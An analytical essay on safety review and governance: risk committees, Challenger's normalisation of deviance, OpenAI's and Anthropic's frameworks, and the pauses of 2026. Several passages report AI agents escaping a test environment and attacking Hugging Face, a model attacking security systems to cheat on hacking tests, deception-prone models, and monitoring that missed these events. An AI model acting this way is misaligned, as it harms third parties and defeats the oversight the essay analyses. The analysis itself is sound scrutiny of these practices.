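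Some evidence suggests that attitudes to risk persist. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012), in *This Time Is the Same*, found that banks whose shares did badly in the 1998 financial crisis tended to do badly again a decade later. If this reflects a lasting culture, a new committee may not change much.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly deal with this problem by comparing the same bank at different times, which removes the effect of constant differences in culture but not of changes in culture. A new, more cautious chief executive might strengthen the risk function and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the comparison would attribute both changes to the committee.

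Structure probably helps, but by less than the raw comparisons suggest. The index also includes measures that are hard to fake. A bank can change a reporting line quickly, as SVB's example suggests, but when it pays a risk officer almost as much as the chief executive, employees can see that the officer's objections count.

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Few AI companies have risk committees, according to SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. OpenAI does have internal review bodies, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes their powers.

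Staff test each major new model for dangerous capabilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of senior staff. The group judges whether the model has reached a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can ask for deeper tests or an outside expert's opinion. It makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

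OpenAI's leadership can also decide without consulting the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the chair and the members, who serve renewable one-year terms, so a member who objects too often may not be reappointed. Under the framework, the group should also keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

OpenAI's rule lets executives act without the group's advice, whether to be more cautious or to release a model. The argument for keeping such a group advisory is that a single decision-maker is easier to hold responsible than a committee, and that a company may need to withdraw a dangerous model at once. This argument supports letting executives act without the group only when they want to be more cautious.

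The board's Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has more authority. It can demand information and review leadership's decisions, which the board can reverse. An October 2025 agreement between OpenAI and the attorneys general of California and Delaware also lets the committee halt a release.

The committee's weaknesses are its limited time and independence. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign group's critique, repeats an objection that a few part-time directors cannot realistically oversee the company's safety work. It also points out that nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's controlling non-profit also sit on the board of its for-profit company. The two exceptions are Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the non-profit's board and the committee in September 2026 and brings expertise of the kind that Rossi found missing at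 SVB. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

That same month OpenAI decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that in tests the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so the decision had a commercial cost, and it shows that bad test results can stop a release. It is weaker evidence of the reviewers' power, because executives may have agreed with them, and a committee's authority is tested only when it refuses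 a release that executives want.

Reviewers also depend on staff to bring them bad news. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or to work with outside experts. They deny leaking to the press and say they followed company norms in dealing with outsiders. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and people who have just lost their jobs are not neutral judges of morale. But the fear they describe would be damaging even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them, since other staff would still be unsure what they were allowed to say.

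### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and OpenAI's reply. The company reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public. The team was disbanded weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

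OpenAI denied the central claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Other coverage, such as *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026), repeated the claim as a report and did not independently confirm it. *OpenAI Report Card* places the team's end just before the Hugging Face attack, which conflicts with the Financial Times's dates.

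Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular risks, but they disagree about whether a team still exists when its work is arranged that way. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together. If OpenAI's description is accurate, Jain does, but one executive with many other duties may have less time for this than a dedicated team had.

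Credit Suisse's experience suggests looking at whom a risk team reports to instead of what it is called. Its business unit had its own risk team, run by a former salesman, which withheld a crucial figure from the independent risk department. OpenAI's specialists would be in a similar position if they answered to managers whose success depended on releasing models. Reporting to a head of safety is better, provided she also controls their appraisals and pay. SVB's risk officer reported to the right committee, but the committee based its judgment of her largely on the chief executive's opinion.

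### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic gives much of the reviewing role to one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to develop or release models, based on the company's risk assessments. The officer also reviews major contracts, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and handles reports that staff have broken it.

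This is more authority than OpenAI's advisory group has, because the officer and the chief executive decide together whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. Its governance rules also set no fixed term for the officer and no protection against dismissal, so an officer who refused to approve a release might have to rely on the board's support. The officer also interprets the policy and proposes changes to it, which concentrates a lot of judgement in one employee. As a partial safeguard, staff can report concerns about the officer to a board member.

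The Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside Anthropic's management. Its members have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. On 29 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the Trust the right to request an external review of the risk reports the company publishes every three to six months, to approve or reject the company's choice of external reviewers, and to receive regular briefings.

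These changes give the Trust better information and better access to expertise, but they don't let it stop a release. Normally the chief executive and the officer approve a risk report before sharing it with the Trust and the board. External reviewers have about 30 days to comment after receiving it. Unless Anthropic chooses to wait, their criticism may come after the decision it concerns, although it could still influence the next one.

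The board and the Trust must both give explicit approval in one situation, when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. The requirement makes sense, because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument tempting. But Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the officer review it before it goes to the board and the Trust, so these two officials apparently judge how much it depends on the argument. If they conclude that marginal risk played only a minor part, they can approve the report themselves and inform the Trust afterwards.

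## How years without an accident weaken a review

Even a reviewer with real authority can get worse at the job when nothing goes wrong for years. Reviewers are more likely to miss faults that seldom turn up. Organisations may also notice a warning, discuss it at length and gradually come to regard it as normal. More observant reviewers are little help then, because the organisation already knows about the fault and has decided to live with it.

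### Rare faults are easier to miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, where prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target.

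People seem to miss rare targets for several reasons. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find a target want stronger evidence before they report one, look directly at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a bias in which people get so used to answering "absent" that they do it too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention.

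Professionals also miss more problems when problems are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case, and the share of cancers in their workload rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one sitting, so that half the images they saw showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were not simply too hard to see.

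The six radiologists knew that the second reading was an experiment, so the two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues reply that people should, if anything, try harder when they believe a real patient is involved. Another study, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, although the task may have been too easy to reveal one.

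Reviewers may be more likely to miss a particular fault if it is rare, even if they often find others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who corrects small errors every day could still miss a rare, serious one.

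In the harm formula, this links *p*, the share of proposals with a serious fault, to *d*, the chance of finding it. Suppose, as before, that *p* is 2% and *d* is 0.8, so 40 faults in every 10,000 proposals get past the reviewers. People then clean up their proposals because they know they will be reviewed, and *p* falls to 0.5%. Because faults are now rare, *d* slips to 0.6. Only 20 faults get through, even though the reviewers have got worse at finding them. But if *p* returns to 2% in a rushed year before the reviewers recover, 80 get through, twice as many as at the start.

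These numbers are invented, and people in the experiments examined pictures fairly quickly. A committee that spends weeks on a safety document may behave differently. If the effect carries over, it will be hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and others tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms. Planting faults in the material under review would use the same principle.

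### O-ring erosion before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed the joint, and the designers assumed that hot gas would never damage either.

NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, held a flight readiness review before every launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the book that introduced the concept of normalisation of deviance. She found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially acknowledged that the risk had risen, examined the evidence and officially accepted the risk, after which the shuttle flew again. The main steps below come from her account and the presidential commission's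 investigation of the Challenger accident.

| Date | What engineers found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Hot gas had eroded a primary ring | Engineers blamed holes in the putty that shielded it, and flights continued |
| December 1982 | The backup ring might not seal under pressure | NASA stopped counting it as a reliable backup, then waived the requirement for one |
| February 1984 | Erosion in both boosters | Engineers calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and showed that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing |
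| January 1985 | Gas had blown past primary rings after the coldest launch so far | Reviewers judged the condition acceptable |
| June 1985 | On an April flight, a primary ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded its backup | A NASA manager imposed a formal bar on launches, then waived it for each later flight |

Any erosion surprised the engineers in 1981, but by 1984 they had calculated how much to expect. When later flights stayed within that limit, it looked as if they understood the joint. Each decision to accept the risk also became a precedent for the next. Vaughan argues that managers followed NASA's rules and did not knowingly gamble with the astronauts' lives. In her account, some of the engineers who opposed the last launch had helped to justify earlier ones.

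Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were fit to fly, but on the evening before the Challenger launch, its engineers found themselves having to prove that the launch was unsafe. Freezing weather was forecast, and they recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as 53°F, the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged the evidence. The engineers could not say at what temperature the O-rings would fail, and gas had also blown past a ring on a warm day. Thiokol's managers conferred privately and withdrew the objection.

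*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) attributes this reversal to pressure from a launch schedule that had already slipped several times. Vaughan gives more weight to the earlier reviews. They had officially accepted the risk of the eroding joint, so anyone who wanted to stop had to explain what had changed.

Better evidence was available that night. The engineers had looked for a link between temperature and ring damage mainly among flights that had damaged rings. The commission later included the undamaged flights and found damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, and on all four at 63°F or colder. The launch went ahead with the joints far colder than on any earlier flight.

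### What 24 safe flights could show

Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. If each flight has the same independent chance *r* of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − *r*)^24. The 95% upper bound is the value of *r* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

**(1 − r)^24 = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117**

The record was therefore compatible with losing about 12% of flights, or one in every eight or nine.

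| Flights without a loss | 95% upper bound on the loss rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

The 24th success lowered the bound by only half a percentage point, from 12.2% to 11.7%. At the 1985 pace of nine flights a year, NASA would have needed about 33 years of flying without a failure to lower it to 1%.

A clean record also does little to distinguish a fairly safe system from an extremely safe one. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, typically from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. A run of 24 safe flights was almost certain if management's figure was right, but still had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers' was. Someone who first thought the two figures equally likely should, after those flights, have given the engineers'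 figure a 44% chance, down from 50%.

The successful flights probably felt more informative than they were because each one confirmed a prediction. Engineers said the rings would erode a little and still seal, and the shuttle came back with slightly eroded rings. But a flight counted as a safe landing whether the primary ring was untouched or the backup had only just held. Managers who counted landings saw an unbroken record even though there were several close calls in the inspection reports.

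The calculation also assumes that every flight is alike. The 24 earlier flights were an even weaker guide to a launch on a much colder morning. Assessors of the RAF's Nimrod aircraft later took similar comfort from 30 years of flying.

### Drift under cost and workload

Vaughan shows how people came to accept each step. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general explanation of why such steps tend to lead towards danger. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he describes work as bounded by three limits. The organisation goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third.

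Managers look for savings, which moves work away from the financial limit, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from the workload limit. Both tend to push work towards the safety limit. People get constant feedback about money and tiredness, but they often learn where the safety limit is only by crossing it.

Backups make that limit even harder to see. If two people check the same document, one can skip the check for years without visible harm, because the other usually catches the fault. The second person may be skipping it too, for the same reason. Rasmussen argued that defences in depth tend to erode like this when an organisation is under pressure to cut costs. Reviews are an obvious target, because each one takes time and few prevent a disaster that anyone can point to.

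Finding examples that fit Rasmussen's model is easier than testing it. He gives no way of measuring how close an organisation is to the safety limit, so after an accident almost any earlier saving can look like a step towards it.

### The organisations that had no accident

Normalisation of deviance has a similar problem, because researchers usually diagnose it after a disaster. Investigators search the files, find a warning sign that managers tolerated, and conclude that tolerating it led to the disaster. They seldom examine the files of organisations that tolerated similar signs and came to no harm.

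In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 organisations drift from their safety rules. Over ten years, 2% of the drifting organisations and 1% of the others have a serious accident, which makes 12 accidents after drift and four without it. Drift doubles the risk, but 588 of the 600 drifting organisations have no accident. A researcher who studies only the 16 accidents will find drift in 75% of them and may conclude that it almost always leads to disaster. To work out how much drift raises the risk, the researcher would also need to know how many organisations drifted and how many did not.

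Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. This suggests that normalisation is common, which makes it harder to predict disaster from any one instance. NASA flew with many other known anomalies that never destroyed a shuttle.

The objection is less damaging to Vaughan's account of Challenger. NASA and Thiokol wrote down their reasons before each launch, so documents from before the accident show their growing tolerance of erosion. The case cannot show how often such tolerance ends in a loss, or how many of the accepted risks were reasonable.

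### Four mechanisms in AI development

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies face the same conditions NASA faced before the Challenger disaster. They draw four mechanisms from earlier research and illustrate them with Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that their argument is mainly conceptual, and some of the mechanisms fit AI development better than others.

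Production pressure is the explanation that fits best. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that David Robinson left the company and wrote in The Atlantic that its sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. Such pressure does not always lead to a release, however, since OpenAI dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor test results.

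*False assurance from prior success* is a reasonable worry. According to Barkett and colleagues, each generation of models that companies release without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards. Even if all 12 of the launches Robinson worked on had gone perfectly, the upper bound on the chance of a serious accident per launch would be 22%. The models also became more capable over time, so the early launches are weak evidence about later ones. But the paper by Barkett and colleagues does not trace any particular release decision to this reasoning.

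*Structural secrecy* means that the division of labour and chains of reporting keep warnings from the people who could act on them. In a well-documented example, a manager at Credit Suisse apparently never passed on the margin estimate for Archegos. For AI companies, the paper relies mostly on public statements by safety researchers who resigned. They may well be right, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff.

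*Erosion of independent oversight* fits worst of the four. Barkett and colleagues call it perhaps the most advanced, but they also describe AI governance as embryonic. The companies mostly define, run and enforce their own tests, which is a serious weakness, but it isn't erosion if outside oversight was never strong.

Normalising deviance also requires a norm to deviate from. NASA had a clear design standard, and everyone could see that an eroded ring departed from it. AI companies are still working out their standards, so a looser rule may be a sign of drift or of better knowledge. As a partial test, Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether policy changes follow new information about safety, which would indicate learning, or competitors' moves, which would indicate normalised deviance. Published revisions of safety frameworks make this possible to check, at least roughly.

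### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had received several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Months earlier, two employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time, according to a New York Times report carried in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said that no extra security measures followed. OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems (The New York Times, 2026).

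Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two later warnings recorded in OpenAI's technical report. In May an internal team noticed agents doing things they were not allowed to do, including going online. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI later acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

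The main attack on Hugging Face took place between 8 and 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of its own role until about a week after the breach. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on 20 July and publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

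Besides pausing some of its work, OpenAI changed its monitoring rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it acknowledges that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. The new rules cover all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at or above a set capability use tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

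This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the eve of the Challenger launch it fell on those who wanted to delay. The rule could still weaken through the prevalence effect. If nearly every alert is false, staff may start dismissing them after a quick look, and each one will still be recorded as handled on time.

The incident has some features of normalisation of deviance, including early warnings, pressure to release and a decision to carry on. But normalisation requires people to accept a known departure repeatedly, and the published record contains only one alert that staff reviewed and decided not to act on. The record does not show that those staff knew what the other team had seen in May or had let similar alerts pass before, so they may have made just one bad judgement.

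The employees' emails are stronger evidence of production pressure than of structural secrecy, because the warning did reach the executives. They don't show a standard slipping either, because the review's monitoring had never covered all the test runs. Axios also reports disclosures by Anthropic and Meta that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Several companies' tests may therefore have failed to keep up with their models, as happened with the offshore drilling exclusions.

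Establishing normalisation would require a series of similar alerts and the reasons staff gave for dismissing each one. The outside review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, covered only 7 to 13 July, so it could not provide that history. Official inquiries might provide it. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) list investigations by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They urge investigators to focus on management's decisions, because talk of "rogue" agents could help the company's defence.

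## Rules the company can rewrite: AI safety frameworks

NASA had to issue a waiver before each launch to keep flying with a joint that no longer met the agency's own standard, and the waivers left a record. An AI company has an easier option because it wrote its own safety framework. If a model is about to break a rule, the company can change the rule. The first frameworks date from 2023, when language models did little more than chat, so some changes are sensible. Other changes remove a limit just as it starts to matter.

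### Threshold, test, safeguard, pause

Most frameworks consist of if-then commitments. The company names a capability threshold and tests its new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have particular safeguards in place, and if they aren't ready, it stops developing or releasing the model until they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such conditions for halting development among the features these policies share.

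OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes an obstacle to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases such a model. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because the model could do serious harm before release. The framework's 2025 version did not specify the development safeguards, and it required staff to "halt further development" until OpenAI had specified them.

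An AI company chooses its own thresholds, tests and consequences and can revise any of them, whereas surgeons and federal agencies cannot redefine the event that makes their reviews due. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed amendments, but the chief executive or a delegate decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments and the board approves them. California, New York and the EU now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still write it.

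### Anthropic's first three years

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 set stricter rules for more dangerous ones, and Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. Anthropic hoped the policy would push its staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other companies to adopt similar rules. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months.

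| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safety levels with required safeguards |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Interval between evaluations raised from three to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Implied pause dropped; Risk Reports and Roadmap added |
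| 3.1–3.3 | April–May 2026 | Clarifications; more powers for the Trust; revised weapons threshold |

With version 2.0, Anthropic published a review of its first-year compliance with the policy. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended. Some tests had omitted basic ways to get a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to provide the safety margin the policy called for, to cover a sixfold increase in scale. They had replaced some placeholder tasks with better ones, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk.

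Anthropic deserves credit for looking for these lapses and publishing them. Its remedy for the late evaluations is harder to defend. Anthropic explained that staff had used the three days to improve the tests, and that a longer interval would prevent rushed work. That justifies some extra time, but the new interval added about 30 times the extra time the tests had needed, when a two-week grace period would have solved the same problem.

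The difference matters because models keep improving between tests. If the ability a test measures doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months and 2.8 in six, so a longer interval needs a wider safety margin. Yet Anthropic acknowledged in the same review that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, explains that this commitment implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

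The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025. It also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. But Anthropic had also committed to protecting more capable future models from theft by foreign states, and it now only recommends this to the industry.

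Anthropic publishes two kinds of document in place of the pause. Risk Reports describe a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards against those harms, and assess the overall risk. They can also cover models that only Anthropic's staff use. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals on which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, though the company does not treat them as binding.

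By 2 April, less than six weeks after publishing the Roadmap, Anthropic had met two of its goals: launching some ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how better data retention could improve its safeguards. Anyone at the company can easily verify that a project has started or a report exists, but neither is evidence that the risk has fallen. Anthropic then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for the work itself, which should be more informative.

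Version 3.0 also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The old policy required Anthropic to write an "affirmative case" for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This document had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold. It added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage as a precaution.

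Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the threshold in version 3.0 and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic now recommends that the industry produce a "strong argument" for safety at that point, but no longer commits to making the affirmative case itself. The Risk Reports may cover some of the same material.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

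Anthropic argues that one company cannot keep the world safe by stopping alone, because less careful companies would take the lead and the company that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 3% if a careful company and a careless one both continue, 4% if only the careful one stops, and 1% if both stop. The careful company should then press for a joint halt and continue its own work until there is one.

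The conclusion depends on the 4%. If competition from the careful company makes the careless one hurry, the chance might fall to 2% if the careful company stopped alone, and the same reasoning would favour a pause. Nobody has measured either figure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing the 4%. Its argument is stronger for safeguards that no company can build by itself. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which says that meeting its highest standard for protecting AI models from theft is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

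Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has explained Anthropic's reasoning at length. One of the company's arguments is that if declaring that a model has reached a threshold triggers a very expensive safeguard or a pause, the company has a reason not to declare it. In the harm formula, a stricter consequence raises *a*, the chance that a finding changes the decision, but it can lower *d*, the chance that reviewers report a fault. If *a* is 0.9 and nervous reviewers report 40% of faults, the review stops 36% of all faults. With a milder consequence, *a* might be 0.6 and *d* 0.8, and the review would stop 48%. But if the consequence is so mild that *a* falls to 0.3 while *d* stays at 0.8, the review would stop only 24%. Version 3.0 is therefore an improvement only if Risk Reports change decisions.

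The incentive had not visibly overcome Anthropic's caution before. Anthropic says that when it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it put the stricter safeguards in place anyway. But it was able to meet the ASL-3 requirements, and the temptation would have been greater at the higher levels. Anthropic could also have defined those levels loosely enough to meet them easily, which would have turned the framework into a formality without anyone having to announce a retreat. It rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

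### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, regard the change as a broken promise. The argument for this view is that a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, so a company that withdraws it as that moment approaches has given no real protection. People may also have relied on the promise, including staff who chose to work at Anthropic and lawmakers who thought companies could restrain themselves.

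In Anthropic's defence, the promise always had an exception. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception considerably, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic would press the US government to regulate the risk.

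Williams and Freund consider the collective action problem real, but they point out that Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding. The new version also reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and needed a reason to lower them, whereas now it starts from weaker ones and adds more only if its rivals do so or it has a clear lead. NASA's managers made a similar reversal on the eve of the Challenger launch.

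Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to view it more favourably. Losing the pause troubled them less partly because they had doubted Anthropic would ever use it. They think the company could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the exception, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They prefer the last option because invoking the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

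This is a weak reason to prefer version 3.0, which leaves the same temptation in place. Anthropic may still rely on marginal risk if the board and the Trust approve. If the pause had remained the default, the company would at least have had to explain each exception publicly. Williams and Freund themselves wanted further commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for the Roadmap's goals. They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying the Risk Reports.

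### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar exception to version 2 of its framework. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own safeguards in that area of capability. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

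OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's version 2.0, which let the company lower its safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a threshold. But they still allow standards to fall a long way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own to 65%, and then to 55% if the rival slipped to 50%. The more harm the rival's model already makes possible, the easier it is to argue that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add little, and OpenAI makes that judgement itself.

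The same revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that the risk of AI manipulating people did not meet its definition of severe harm, and called for society-wide solutions. It also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of having its own testers continuously try to defeat the safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI wrote in version 2 of its framework that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but its model Astra reached Critical before that update.

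| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and a plan to rewrite the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted its largest planned training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |
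| 25–26 September | Announced a second pause |
| 1 October | Ended the second pause |

The first pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety. In mid-August, a significant number of other research tasks involving Astra were still on hold until they could meet tougher security rules. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

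OpenAI declared that a threshold had been reached even though its own rule then required a halt. This is good evidence that a voluntary framework can be more than a formality, and that companies will not always avoid such declarations. But the halt was milder than the rule's wording suggests. Some training and testing of Astra continued under stricter controls, and OpenAI released the model 27 days after its first announcement.

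OpenAI can reply that the rule required a halt only until it had specified safeguards for the Critical level. But it specified them in August, when the model was finished or nearly finished and a lenient standard would have been most convenient. A standard written in 2025 would have been more credible.

The safeguards OpenAI described seem substantial. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. The test gave models very hard hacking tasks, on which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and Sol 59%. About one attempt in 12 got past Astra's own refusals, leaving OpenAI's other filters to stop it. OpenAI also restricted access to the model's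 most advanced hacking abilities. It justified the release by the strength of these safeguards and did not rely on the clause about rivals.

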